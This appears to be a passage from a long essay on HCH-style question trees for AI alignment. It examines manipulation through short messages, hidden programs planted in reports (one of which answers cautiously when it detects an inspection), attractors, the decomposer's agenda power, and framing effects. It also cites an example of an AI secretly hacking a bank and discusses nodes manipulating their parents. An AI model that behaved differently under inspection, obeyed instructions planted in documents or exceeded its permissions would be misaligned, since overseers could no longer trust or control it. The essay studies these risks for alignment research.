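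Applied to the dams, their result counts against the hope that a narrow channel will favour the truth. Telling a thousand towns which dams are good takes about 880 bits, or 0.88 bits per town. A "no" from the firm removes all of a town's doubt, but a "yes", which the firm gives 60% of the time, leaves one bit of doubt. The firm's report therefore conveys only 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 bits per town, or about 280 bits in total. A 300-bit channel would be too narrow for the whole truth but wide enough for nearly all of the firm's influence.

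*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), by Yunus Aybas and Eray Turkel, offers some support for short messages. It studies persuaders who have fewer messages than they would like. An additional message never hurts the persuader, but it doesn't always give the listener more information, and the listener is sometimes better off without it. If the town had to choose among twenty designs, for example, a one-word limit might stop the firm from tailoring its recommendation to each result. Whether this would help the town depends on the details. For a yes-or-no decision, the firm needs only two possible messages, and cutting those to one would leave it unable to tell the town anything.

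Limiting the length of answers may do a lot to curb rhetoric, although some slogans work despite being short. It may do very little about which facts are selected, and can even protect a misleading selection by cutting details that would expose it, such as a surveyor's account of what his figures left out.

A tree can include separate questions about such details. "How many bad dams pass this test?" is a short question, and "Three in seven" is a short answer. But the towns in the example already know this and still gain nothing, so they need evidence from a source the firm did not choose. Suppose that the archive allows a second, independent test that passes every good dam and one in five of the bad ones. A dam that fails this test is certainly bad. Only 44% of dams can pass (the 30% that are good plus a fifth of the 70% that are bad), so the firm can never win approval for more than 44%,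 whatever it reports. At least two thirds of the approved dams would be good. A question tree can easily obtain this kind of second opinion, provided that some node requests it and the source is independent.

### Udell's other defences

Besides keeping messages short, Udell proposed copying a careful person who would work in a serious, professional frame of mind. He thought this would deal with most ideological arguments, but he was more worried about threats. A node might use a computer to search for unexpected consequences of a theory and receive a valid proof that someone will torture many copies of him unless he obeys. Even a level-headed person might give in. Nobody has yet found a convincing proof of this sort, but Udell thought one could exist. Once a node believed such a proof, a warning to the parent could be very short.

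He therefore wanted nodes to follow a rulebook. They would never run an unrestricted search over possible computations, and they might refuse to answer political questions or questions about how to respond to threats. Extra copies would read what other nodes wrote and remove any nodes that seemed to have changed sides, which would roughly double the work. Saunders suggested to him that AI systems could also debate whether a question was too manipulative for a node to read.

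The commenter who had raised the problem of follow-up questions doubted several of these measures. A system that learned to follow the rulebook during training might later meet a situation it wasn't trained for, with stronger reasons to break the rules. In the debate, each AI system wins by convincing the judge, so the judge faces the same danger of persuasion that the debate was meant to remove.

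The same commenter pointed out that an honest node can have reasons to manipulate its parent. Suppose the parent asks a copy of Hugh for the capital of France, but the copy knows that the world will end unless he answers "42". He will answer "42", and most people would want him to. If the rules allow only the names of cities, he will look for a city that conveys the same message. In less extreme cases, a node may believe that its parent is asking the wrong question and choose the answer most likely to change that question. Shorter messages do not remove this motive. Udell hoped that a modest assistant that just did the work it was given would be enough at first, but the commenter had seen no argument that copying a person would produce such an assistant.

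Another commenter asked what HCH could still do under the rulebook, since moral and social progress is bound to be political. Udell accepted this limit. He thought people were hopeless at reasoning about politics, and that more advanced systems could help with it later. Under his stricter rule, the top node in the dam tree might have to refuse the question, because whether a town should flood eleven farms is political.

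This commenter also asked about opponents outside the tree. An unfriendly AI system could search for a text that looks harmless but leads the nodes to write a harmful question themselves. Udell replied that he had assumed that no such opponent could send anything to HCH, so he had not tried to defend against one.

### Safe steps in someone else's program

An outside opponent might not need to persuade any node. A commenter called eric_langlois warned that meta-execution can run any program. Christiano had offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) for the best evidence that his approach would fail, and eric_langlois received $3,000 of it.

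The argument uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what to write and where to move next. A tree could keep the tape behind one pointer and the position of the head behind another. One node reads the symbol at that position, another finds the rule that applies, and a third writes the new symbol and moves the head. The nodes repeat these steps, each seeing only a symbol or a rule, until the program ends without any node seeing the whole program.

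The building firm could hide such a program in an appendix called "How to calculate the benefits", with several thousand small steps. A typical step might tell the reader to compare two entries in a table and go to line 212 if the first is larger. Every node does what it was asked, and the last step produces the word "build". The program could also be written to give a more cautious answer if the question looks like part of an inspection.

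Meta-execution can run any program, though a particular group of nodes will not necessarily run one it finds in a report. But eric_langlois suspected that it would be hard to stop a useful group from doing so. On common processors, the single instruction that copies data is enough to build any program. Limiting the length of the computation would not solve the problem, because a harmful program can be short.

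One answer is that nodes can run a program without obeying it. They could report that "the firm's method recommends building", just as they recorded the sentence about moral necessity as the firm's opinion. The answer would then reach the top node labelled as the firm's conclusion. This works only if every node on the way up keeps the label, and a tight length limit encourages nodes to shorten the answer to "build".

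Nodes could also have a rule against following instructions they find in documents. One participant in a related discussion thought there was a strong case that a group of people who avoided running arbitrary programs would be safe. Another replied that human society is also a group of people, and it often does things no intelligent person would have decided to do. The rule is hard to apply to small steps, because a step like comparing two entries in a table is also a normal part of honest work.

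Random variation in how nodes respond offers some protection. If each step goes as the attacker expects 99% of the time, a program of a thousand steps runs perfectly only about once in 23,000 attempts. But long chains of honest work in the tree have to succeed too. If the tree uses extra copies and majority votes to correct mistakes, these will also correct mistakes in the attacker's program.

Saunders, who had pointed out that small pieces make such inputs harder to notice, thought that the tree's users might have to accept this weakness and hope that harmful inputs are rare or seldom work. A node that could read the whole appendix might detect that nobody calculates flood benefits this way. But that node would also be the most exposed to anything persuasive in the text, so adding it would give up part of the protection that small pieces provide.

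Safe steps can go wrong even if nobody plants a program. *Universality and security amplification*, by Christiano, gives the example of a tree with the questions "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both seem harmless. In the dam tree, the first answer might be "dry cellars and low taxes". The best way to achieve exactly that might be to clear the houses from the flood plain, which nobody in the town wants. Whoever answers the second question never learns this, because the first answer had no room for everything else people care about. Christiano thought the people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause such results, and that being sensible would not be enough.

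### Ideas that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner, another writer on HCH, thought it was somewhat misleading to picture an attacker searching for the perfect message. He compared the failures of HCH to attractors, the states towards which a changing system tends to settle. An attractor in HCH is a small set of messages where a person who reads one writes another from the same set. In one of his examples, very sad text prompts a copy to write more very sad text, which has the same effect on the next copy. The copies produce such a pattern themselves, without anyone having to search for it.

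The strict definition suits questions passed down the tree better than answers passed up. A parent's answer also depends on its own question and on the other replies it receives, so hardly any set of answers would reproduce itself every time. Steiner therefore spoke of probable attractors, which reproduce themselves with high probability and may last only a limited number of levels. If a pattern has a 99% chance of surviving each level, it has about a 90% chance of surviving ten. At 80% per level, that chance falls to about 11%.

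Patterns last because people repair them. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashed viewers into passing it on would make a terrible attractor, because a small copying error would ruin it. Steiner expected durable attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". Udell had been imagining something like the flashing lights, or their equivalent in text, and said that Steiner's point had changed his mind significantly.

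Suspicion might grow as it passes up the dam tree. A node finds that the firm's report skips the 1950s and tells its parent, "The 1950s are missing." The parent reports that the firm's figures are unreliable, and the node above concludes that the firm is hiding something. Even if a message reads only "figures unclear", a reader who already distrusts building firms will supply the accusation. The later messages can leave out the 1950s entirely, even if those years were missing only because the town kept no records then.

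Short messages would filter out patterns that depend on exact wording or a long argument. They might favour the patterns Steiner had in mind, because readers fill the gaps in a short message from their own habits. Steiner suspected that narrow channels between copies, and the expectation that each copy return an answer, could push the results away from what people normally conclude. He also thought using copies of one person would probably make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. He offered all of this as speculation, and nobody has measured it in a working tree.

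One participant in the discussion answered that human researchers also pass ideas to one another and to their future selves. If a tree of their copies would end up in a strange attractor, their own research might too, so the tree would be no worse. Steiner agreed that ordinary life probably has attractors, but said a person can pass far more to their future self than one copy can pass to another. The other participant suggested using many different people instead of identical copies. That would be a mixed tree, which brings back people with their own agendas.

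Some attractors may be good. Steiner suggested that well-considered answers might encourage more of them, though he saw no reason to expect a single pattern to produce good reasoning on every question. The kind of answer matters as well as its length. A reader can embellish "The figures are unreliable" much more than "Nine". A tree that allowed only numbers would probably block most moods and suspicions, but it would still pass on the result of the firm's test.

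Randomly varying the wording protects less against attractors than against a fixed trigger phrase, because readers recover the same meaning from different wordings. Varying the readers or their frame of mind would help more. Christiano had noticed a related danger, that a large group selects for the patterns that spread best within it, and that these patterns might come to pursue aims of their own. He thought applying his methods to whole groups would probably solve this, but he found the problem confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

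## The view that power passes to whoever divides the question

The person at the top of the dam tree asked about costs, flood damage and losses upstream, and decided against the dam. Someone else in that position could have decided in favour of it, with the same archive and equally honest people below. Those who distrust question trees for this reason accept that the fluent speaker would have little chance to make speeches in one, but they expect her influence to pass to the decomposers, who can steer an answer without arguing for anything.

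A decomposer can leave a question out. No node in the dam tree covers alternatives to a dam. Suppose raising the river banks would cost 1 million and prevent 80,000 worth of damage a year. The work would pay for itself in about twelve years, but the top node would be answered without this information, and the town may do nothing about its floods.

A decomposer also chooses the wording. The answer to "How many floods has the town had in the last hundred years?" is nine. If six of those floods came in the last fifty years, asking about fifty years instead raises the estimate of prevented damage from 120,000 to 160,000 a year, and the dam pays for itself in 90 years instead of 150. Both answers are correct, and a reasonable person could defend either period.

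The order of the questions matters when a parent writes each one after seeing the previous answer. If it first asks what would keep the town dry and gets the answer "a dam", it may next ask how to compensate the farmers and never ask whether to flood their farms.

A decomposer can split one side of a question more finely than the other. If it asks one node about the benefits of the dam and five nodes about separate kinds of harm, it will have five answers against the dam and one in favour.

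Someone also has to combine the answers, and the result depends on the rule they use. Suppose four reports describe the dam as affordable, safe and effective but unfair to the farmers upstream. The town should build it if most of these conditions have to be met, but not if all of them do.

Whoever divides the question can influence the answer without any node writing a false or stirring sentence, so limits on length and filters on incoming text do not prevent this influence.

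### Why the other nodes don't object

Somebody writes the agenda for an open meeting too, but at the dam meeting a resident can ask why raising the banks isn't on it. Node A receives only the question of what the dam would cost. It could mention the banks if it has information about them and the length limit leaves room. Node Ba, which counts floods, receives nothing to indicate that anyone is considering a dam.

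Christiano's argument for small pieces points the other way. His guarantee that subquestions become simpler holds only when their purpose is well hidden. An answerer who cannot guess the parent question also cannot judge whether the subquestion is a fair part of it.

The nodes above are not much better placed. The top node receives the answer that the dam would prevent "about 120,000 a year", but not the fact that node B chose to count a century of floods. B could even have tried several periods and selected which figure to report. Ought's command for laying out the whole tree might expose the discarded attempts, but only if someone used it and knew what to look for.

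### When the parts outvote the whole

The rule for combining answers can change the result even if every question is fair and every answer is honest. Suppose a mixed tree has three evaluators. They agree that the town should build the dam only if it can afford to (p) and the losses upstream are acceptable (q), but they disagree about p and q.

| | Affordable? (p) | Losses acceptable? (q) | Build? (both) |
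|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the decomposer asks all three whether to build the dam, they vote two to one against it. But when asked about p and q separately, a majority says "yes" to each, so the decomposer concludes that the town should build.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, where judges may have to decide both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can affect any group that reasons from connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They would do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose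 the sacrifice. Yet each condition has the support of two employees out of three, so a group that votes on the conditions would give up the pay rise against everyone's wishes.

How often this happens depends on how people's views are distributed. If each of three evaluators is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, the votes conflict in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9%. A decomposer who can choose among several ways of dividing the question has more chances to find a conflict.

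Going by the parts can be reasonable, because the evaluators may know more about costs or farms than about the decision as a whole, and because, as List and Pettit point out, many groups have to justify their decisions with reasons. But the decomposer chooses between the two methods and may already have a good idea of how the evaluators will vote.

List and Pettit also proved that a better voting rule cannot remove the conflict. No rule can always produce a consistent set of answers if it allows each person any consistent set of views, counts everyone equally, treats every proposition in the same way, and accepts either the proposition or its negation in every case.

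The table is enough to show this for three people. A rule that counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike can depend only on the number of votes. Here p, q and "not both" have two votes each. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three, and they contradict each other. If two votes are not enough, the group does not accept p, so it must accept "not p", which has one vote. But "both" also has one vote, so the group must accept it too, and it contradicts "not p".

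A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. It might let one person decide, leave some propositions open, or let the votes on p and q settle the conclusion. In a question tree, whoever divides the question usually chooses which requirement to give up.

### Changing the order or the agenda

Many groups settle one issue at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. A parent in a question tree does the same if it records each answer as a fact before writing the next question. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out when the order of decisions changes the result.

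An earlier working paper by List (2002) gives the example of a government with three members. They agree that it can increase spending on any two of education, health and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each member wants to increase spending on a different pair, so each increase has a majority of two to one. All three oppose a tax rise. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise, approves more money for education and health, and then has to refuse more for defence. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes.

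List proved that taking propositions in a different order can reverse a group's decision on one of them exactly when the group's initial views contradict each other about it. He also proved that if the group must decide every proposition, no rule that counts everyone equally can prevent such reversals for every combination of consistent individual views.

The same weakness gives the voters a reason to lie. Suppose taxes come first, and one minister wants more money for education and defence but cares most about defence. If he votes against the education increase, it fails by two votes to one, and the government can still afford defence after approving health. An isolated node rarely has information about the questions before or after its own, so it has less opportunity to vote strategically. Isolation therefore removes some of the power the evaluators would have in a meeting but does not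 reduce the decomposer's power.

Someone who controls the agenda can also replace a question with others that imply its answer. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes the chair of a central bank's board who wants the board to predict inflation, although two of its three members expect none. He removes "prices will rise" from the agenda and adds "the economy will grow" and "if the economy grows, prices will rise". The member who expects inflation accepts both. One of the others accepts only the link between growth and prices, and the third accepts only the prediction of growth. Each new proposition passes two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

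Dietrich asked which rules would make such manoeuvres impossible. Suppose a rule must ensure that changing the agenda never reverses a group's judgment, including judgments that only follow from what the group has accepted. Then, for any agenda with more than one issue, the rule must either always follow the same person or always give the same verdict, whatever people believe.

Weaker protection is sometimes possible. If only judgments on the propositions put to the vote need protection, a group could accept each of p, q and "both" only when every member does. The results would be consistent, but a single partisan could block the acceptance of any proposition. Questions about a single quantity are easier. If evaluators vote on whether the dam would cost at most 8, 9 or 10 million, the majority answers are always consistent, because they match the answers of the evaluator with the middle estimate.

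Any group that votes on connected questions is exposed to the same manoeuvres, so these results give no reason to prefer meetings to trees. They show that a decomposer will sometimes have an opportunity to use these manoeuvres, but not how often people take it. Objecting is easier in a meeting, however. The two board members who expect no inflation can protest when the chair announces what he thinks follows from their votes. If they were isolated nodes in a tree, they would not find out that anyone had drawn that conclusion.

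### Why copies of one person are also exposed

In a single-person tree, copies with the same evidence will usually give the same answer to the same question, so they would not split like the three evaluators. But Dietrich's results assume that changing the agenda does not change what each person believes, and Hugh's answer may depend on how the question is put to him, even if another copy of Hugh wrote it.

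*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that a cautious programme would save 200 people, while a risky programme had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the cautious programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the cautious programme, while the risky one had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 78% of this group chose the risky one.

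If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would change their answer with the wording, because 72% and 78% together exceed 100% by 50 points. A town that chose one resident at random to copy would have at least an even chance of choosing one of these people. Asking a thousand copies would not reveal the problem if they all received the same wording.

Splitting a comparison into two valuations can also reverse its result. Gold and List describe an experiment with two bets, each worth $1.40 on average. The safer bet gave an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. People tended to choose the safer bet, but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. In a later study in a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer bet in pairs like this put a higher price on the other.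 A decomposer might therefore get one answer by asking a copy of Hugh whether the dam is better than higher banks, and the opposite answer by asking one copy what the dam is worth and another what higher banks are worth.

Gold and List explain such effects with List's model of order. Different wordings lead a person to think of different considerations first, which changes the answer if the person's initial opinions contain a hidden contradiction. In an example from List's working paper, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to choose what they do after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is wrong, but if he starts with crime, he concludes that it is right.

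List's results imply that a person whose opinions were completely consistent would not reach opposite conclusions in this way, but few people have checked all their opinions against one another. A question tree can also hide the contradiction, because no copy has to consider the conflicting opinions together. For example, a decomposer can ask two copies about freedom, get a "yes" from each, and report that national service is wrong without asking about crime.

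Even people who can see the whole list of subquestions often fail to notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the branching diagrams that engineers use to list what could go wrong with a machine. In one comparison, garage mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many of the failures belonged to each of seven branches, including one for "all other problems". Other mechanics did the same with a diagram that left out three of the branches. They should have counted all the failures from those branches under "all other problems", but they counted only some of them there. College students were also insensitive to what was missing.

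Fischhoff and colleagues found that a problem seemed more important when a diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, but adding detail to the diagram had only small effects. Whoever divides a question would therefore gain more from omitting or splitting a branch than from describing one at length.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three possible reasons for the mistake about missing branches. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the diagram to be complete. In a single-person tree, the person reading the answers would easily trust the list of questions to be complete, because a copy of that person wrote it. The top node is in a similar position to the mechanics when it considers what could go wrong with the dam, although nobody in these experiments worked in a question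 tree.

Tversky developed a more general account with another psychologist, Derek Koehler. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and different descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

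P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "the dam fails" has a support of 1 and "the dam holds" has a support of 4. The judged probability of failure is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose a decomposer then replaces "the dam fails" with "water flows over the top, a gate jams, the foundation gives way, or the dam fails in some other way". The event is the same, but each cause brings its own reasons to mind. If the total support for failure rises to 1.8, the judged probability of failure rises to 1.8/5.8, or 31%. If the decomposer instead lists the ways the dam could hold, and support for holding rises from 4 to 6, the judged probability of failure drops to 1/7, or 14%.

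In each case, the judged probabilities of failing and holding add up to 100%, so nothing in the answer looks wrong. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares different ways of asking, or when nodes judge several causes separately and their estimates add up to more than the estimate for failure as a whole.

Dividing a question can raise the total of people's estimates even when they have no reason to take the division as a hint from the person asking. Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number, which could not hint at anything, and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people judged how often something happens instead of how probable it is. Asking "How many dams in a thousand fail?" may therefore be safer than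 asking for the chance that a particular dam will fail.

The number of possible answers can also affect how likely people judge each one to be. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance, then adjust too little for what they know. They called this partition dependence, because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided.

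The town's record of nine floods in a hundred years implies about a 41% chance of no flood in the next ten years, if floods happen independently. Suppose Hugh's estimate falls halfway between this figure and an equal split among the options he is given. If the options are "no flood" and "at least one flood", he puts the chance of no flood at about 45%. If the options are none, one, two, three, and four or more floods, he puts it at about 30%. His estimate of the chance of at least one flood therefore rises from about 55% to 70%, although the evidence is the same.

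### What happens when nodes shorten their answers

Every node that combines answers also decides how much doubt to pass on. Suppose the dam is worth building only if five things are true. They are independent of one another, and the evidence gives each an 80% chance. Five nodes examine one each and reasonably report "yes". Their parent sees five yeses and reports "yes" too, but the probability that all five are true is

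0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

The case for the dam has about one chance in three of being right. For it to have a 50% chance, each of the five premises would need a probability of about 87%. For the conclusion to be as likely as each premise first seemed, each would need nearly 96%. Whoever divides the question can make this problem worse by splitting the case into more premises, since every added "yes" looks like more support.

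Reporting "80%" takes hardly more room than "yes" and lets the parent multiply the probabilities. But the multiplication is correct only if the premises are independent. If all five doubts concern the same unreliable survey, the premises may be true or false together, which gives the conclusion an 80% chance. If exactly one of the five must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, each premise still has an 80% chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance. Five isolated nodes cannot distinguish these cases, because none has access to the others' reasons for doubt.

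James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss "uncertainty absorption" in their book *Organizations* (1958). It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Recipients can do little to check it, so whoever summarises the evidence gains influence over what the organisation believes.

A manager who doubts a summary can ask for the file. A parent in a question tree can ask further questions, but it first needs a reason to doubt the answer, and a "yes" gives it none. Under a tight reading limit, it couldn't read the file anyway. When Node B reported damage of about 120,000 a year, it decided what "about" meant. If the real range was 40,000 to 300,000, the top node's calculation leaves out the possibilities that the dam would never pay for itself and that it would do so in less than forty years.

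### What a partisan can do from different positions

A decomposer's influence on the answer depends on its position in the tree. A mixed tree with three levels below the top, in which every node above the lowest level asks ten others, has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. Suppose a lottery assigns the positions, and 10% of people are partisans who want the dam whatever the evidence.

| Level | Nodes | Lowest questions each node helps to frame | Chance of at least one partisan |
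|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| First level below | 10 | 100 | 65% |
| Second level below | 100 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| Lowest | 1,000 | 0 | Almost 100% |

The 65% figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, since the chance that all ten nodes on that level are honest is only about 35%. Each lowest question also has three decomposers above it. The chance that at least one of them is a partisan is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so partisans help produce more than a quarter of the lowest questions although they make up a tenth of the people. In a mixed tree with ten levels, the size cousin_it suggested, the 27% would rise to 61%.

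If the same 1,111 people, about 111 of them partisans, met in a hall, a partisan who spoke could influence everybody at once. But everybody could also hear what she was doing, and anyone could answer her. Her success would depend on how well she spoke and how often the chair called on her.

About 100 of the 111 partisans in the tree sit at the lowest level, where each can distort only one answer. The fluent speaker would most likely be among them, and the tree would then limit that speaker's influence, as its supporters hope. But a partisan near the top can decide what hundreds of people work on, even without speaking well, and none of those people will hear an argument they could dispute.

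The lottery matters because it prevents partisans from reaching the top through talent or effort, and nine times out of ten it puts someone honest there. If people can volunteer for the top position or win it by seniority, the partisans have good reason to compete for it. The organisers of the dam meeting would face a similar problem in choosing a chair, but the residents could at least watch the chair at work.

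Counting questions also exaggerates the power of a partisan one level below the top, who controls only one of the ten answers that the top node reads. If the top node follows the majority of those answers, one distorted answer will rarely matter. If it adds up sums of money, one exaggerated figure can outweigh the other nine. If it requires a "yes" from all ten, anyone on that level can block the dam. If 10% of the people were determined opponents of the dam, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them was in a position to block it.

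### Harm without a partisan

A division can be harmful even if the decomposer only wants to help. In Christiano's tree, the first question is "What does the user want?" and the second is which behaviour is best by those values. Nobody in this example is pushing for a particular answer, and a sensible person might well divide the question this way, since it seems considerate to find out what people want before making a plan. But the more the second answer is optimised to fit the first answer's summary of what the user wants, the more the gaps in that summary matter.

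Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably avoid divisions like this, but he was counting on progress in theory instead. Assigning positions by lottery and searching carefully for partisans would not help, because every node in his example is already trying to do what the user wants.

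## The view that question trees lose too much good reasoning

Even a tree that blocked every attempt at persuasion could give worse answers than its members would give alone, because people often rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. In Wei Dai's example, someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can usually translate a new one into good English without being able to say how. This skill depends on reading the whole sentence, so nobody can use it if the tree splits the sentence among its nodes, even if every node is a copy of the same expert.

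Dai could see such a tree matching the best translation software only if its nodes imitated the software at a very low level. The expert would act as a "human transistor" and ignore everything he knew about what words mean.

Christiano thought the nodes could work out what the text meant and then express that meaning in the other language. Dai tested this with a sentence about "some of the undisciplined children in his class", who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano's procedure reached the usual reading, that only some of these children were so restless. Dai also saw another reading, that the undisciplined children in general tended to be like this. Christiano replied that the tree would have to go much deeper to find that reading, and he wasn't sure it could without searching a very large collection of text or deliberately trying out nearby meanings.

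Going deeper takes a lot of work. There are 42 ways to split a six-word sentence in two and keep splitting the parts until only single words remain. For Dai's sentence, which has twenty words, there are about 1.8 billion. Most of this work is repetition that comes with isolation, since the sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words.

Dai also asked how the tree would learn from a customer's complaint about a bad translation. Saunders suggested tracing the wrong word back to the node that produced it. Dai replied that a person who does this relies on a feel for the language to judge whether each intermediate result is sensible, and that the nodes no longer have that feel.

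### Moral judgment as a skill

Dai thought that understanding a request and being helpful might depend on the same kind of knowledge. When he tried to describe how he helps someone, he found that he builds a picture of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request against the person's values and need to stay in control. He could not explain most of the judgment involved. He expected nodes that saw only small pieces to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

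In Dai's example, someone asks an AI system to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the person would object. Christiano considered this a lack of competence, since the system was still trying to help. He thought a system could probably learn to avoid such an obvious mistake.

Less obvious cases are harder. Suppose one of the eleven farmers upstream writes the town a two-page letter. He describes his late wife's orchard, asks who might want the sheep, and says that he will manage. Hugh, who grew up in the valley, reads the letter and realises that the farmer is heartbroken and too proud to object. Nodes that read a few words each would probably miss this and report that the farmer consents.

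The farmer may have written the letter to have this effect on Hugh. A reader who can't be moved by the letter is harder to manipulate, but also less likely to find out what the farm means to its owner.

Losing this kind of knowledge may matter more in moral questions than in translation. A bilingual reader can compare a bad translation with the original. But Christiano proposed HCH as a definition of a person's enlightened judgment, so if the tree leaves out part of that judgment, there is no better version to compare it with, except perhaps Hugh's own reaction to the whole letter.

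### Replacing the person with a table

Saunders also argued that a lookup table could replace Hugh, because a low-bandwidth node can receive only a small, fixed set of inputs. Someone could show Hugh every input and record his responses in the table, and the tree would work just as well. So anyone who doubts that copies of a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could do it.

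In principle a table of responses could replace anybody, since nobody can read more than a limited amount in a lifetime, but longer messages require a much larger table. If each extra word multiplies the number of likely messages by about six, as Saunders's figures imply, a table of responses to 300-word pages would need about 10²³³ entries. A table with 10⁸ entries has room for Hugh's reaction to "Is it wrong to flood a graveyard?" but not for his reaction to the farmer's letter.

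Hugh therefore contributes only his reactions to fragments, and everything else depends on explicit rules for dividing questions and combining answers. Saunders thought it inaccurate to describe such a system as an AI that learns to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from the result. They would need to know in advance how to divide tasks safely, what counts as corrigible, and how to approach philosophical questions. People in a high-bandwidth tree could use their own good sense for some of this.

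This weakens the claim that the tree idealizes a particular person. Suppose the town fills one table with Hugh's responses and another with his sister's. Wherever a rulebook determines the response, the two tables match, and the answer reflects the views of whoever wrote the rulebook. Elsewhere the tables may differ, but only in how Hugh and his sister react to about ten words at a time. A town that can't agree on whom to copy might welcome this, but it could no longer defend the answer as what Hugh would conclude with more time to think.

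### Long arguments, good and bad

A length limit blocks long arguments whether they are good or bad. To separate them, a question tree needs a test that good arguments pass more often than bad ones.

Checking each step separately is one such test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good argument has twenty sound steps and a bad one has nineteen sound steps and one flawed step. The nodes accept 99% of sound steps and 10% of flawed ones. The chance that each argument gets through is then

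good: 0.99²⁰ = 0.82

bad: 0.99¹⁹ × 0.1 = 0.08.

If good and bad arguments are equally common, the tree accepts about ten good ones for every bad one. But if judging each step takes a feel for the subject that the nodes have partly lost, they might accept only 90% of sound steps. The chance of accepting a good argument then falls to 0.12, and the chance of accepting a bad one falls to 0.014. That is still about nine good arguments for every bad one, so the tree guards nearly as well as before, but it now rejects 88% of the good arguments.

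Some good arguments have no separate steps to check. Hugh's reading of the farmer's letter depends on how the letter's details fit together, so nobody could confirm it by looking at the orchard and the sheep separately.

A tree could also require another branch to reach the same conclusion without seeing the argument. If the building firm claims that the old bridge will collapse, a node can ask the road inspector. True conclusions are usually supported by several kinds of evidence, whereas an argument designed to fool one reader often has no other evidence behind it. But this test would reject a discovery that only one person can make.

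The extreme case is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for solving problems in flashes of insight. Alex Zhu repeats a story about him in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the problem is to find n and a house x such that the numbers to the left of x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, an expression made of fractions inside fractions, that solved this problem and every other of the same kind.

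The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree could give each of the 451 possible values of n to a different node. It would find the right answer, n = 288 and x = 204, but not the general solution. Other nodes might discover the general solution another way, but not by dividing up Ramanujan's reasoning, because he could not explain it.

Trees don't exclude intuition altogether. *Intuition*, an essay on dividing reasoning into small tasks, points out that HCH always contains an undivided step, in which a person solves a problem using the answers from lower in the tree. A copy of Ramanujan could have his flash of insight there, if he were allowed to read the whole problem.

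### The comparison with human organisations

In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that working life already shows how badly people divide mental work. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Supporters of HCH say that all its members, unlike real bureaucrats, are trying to help, but Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too. He was deliberately one-sided and said his considered views were usually kinder.

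Wentworth's best examples concern two people who each have half the knowledge they need. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. He expected a business owner who was also an expert in contracts to produce a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen the same gap between product designers and engineers, and between home buyers and mortgage salesmen. People have long had strong financial reasons to close such gaps, but he knew of no good general method.

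An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, so somebody had to understand both. The engineer thought the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But a general method has to divide almost every problem. If a project has a hundred parts, and people have a 99% chance of dividing each one successfully, their chance of dividing them all successfully is only 37%.

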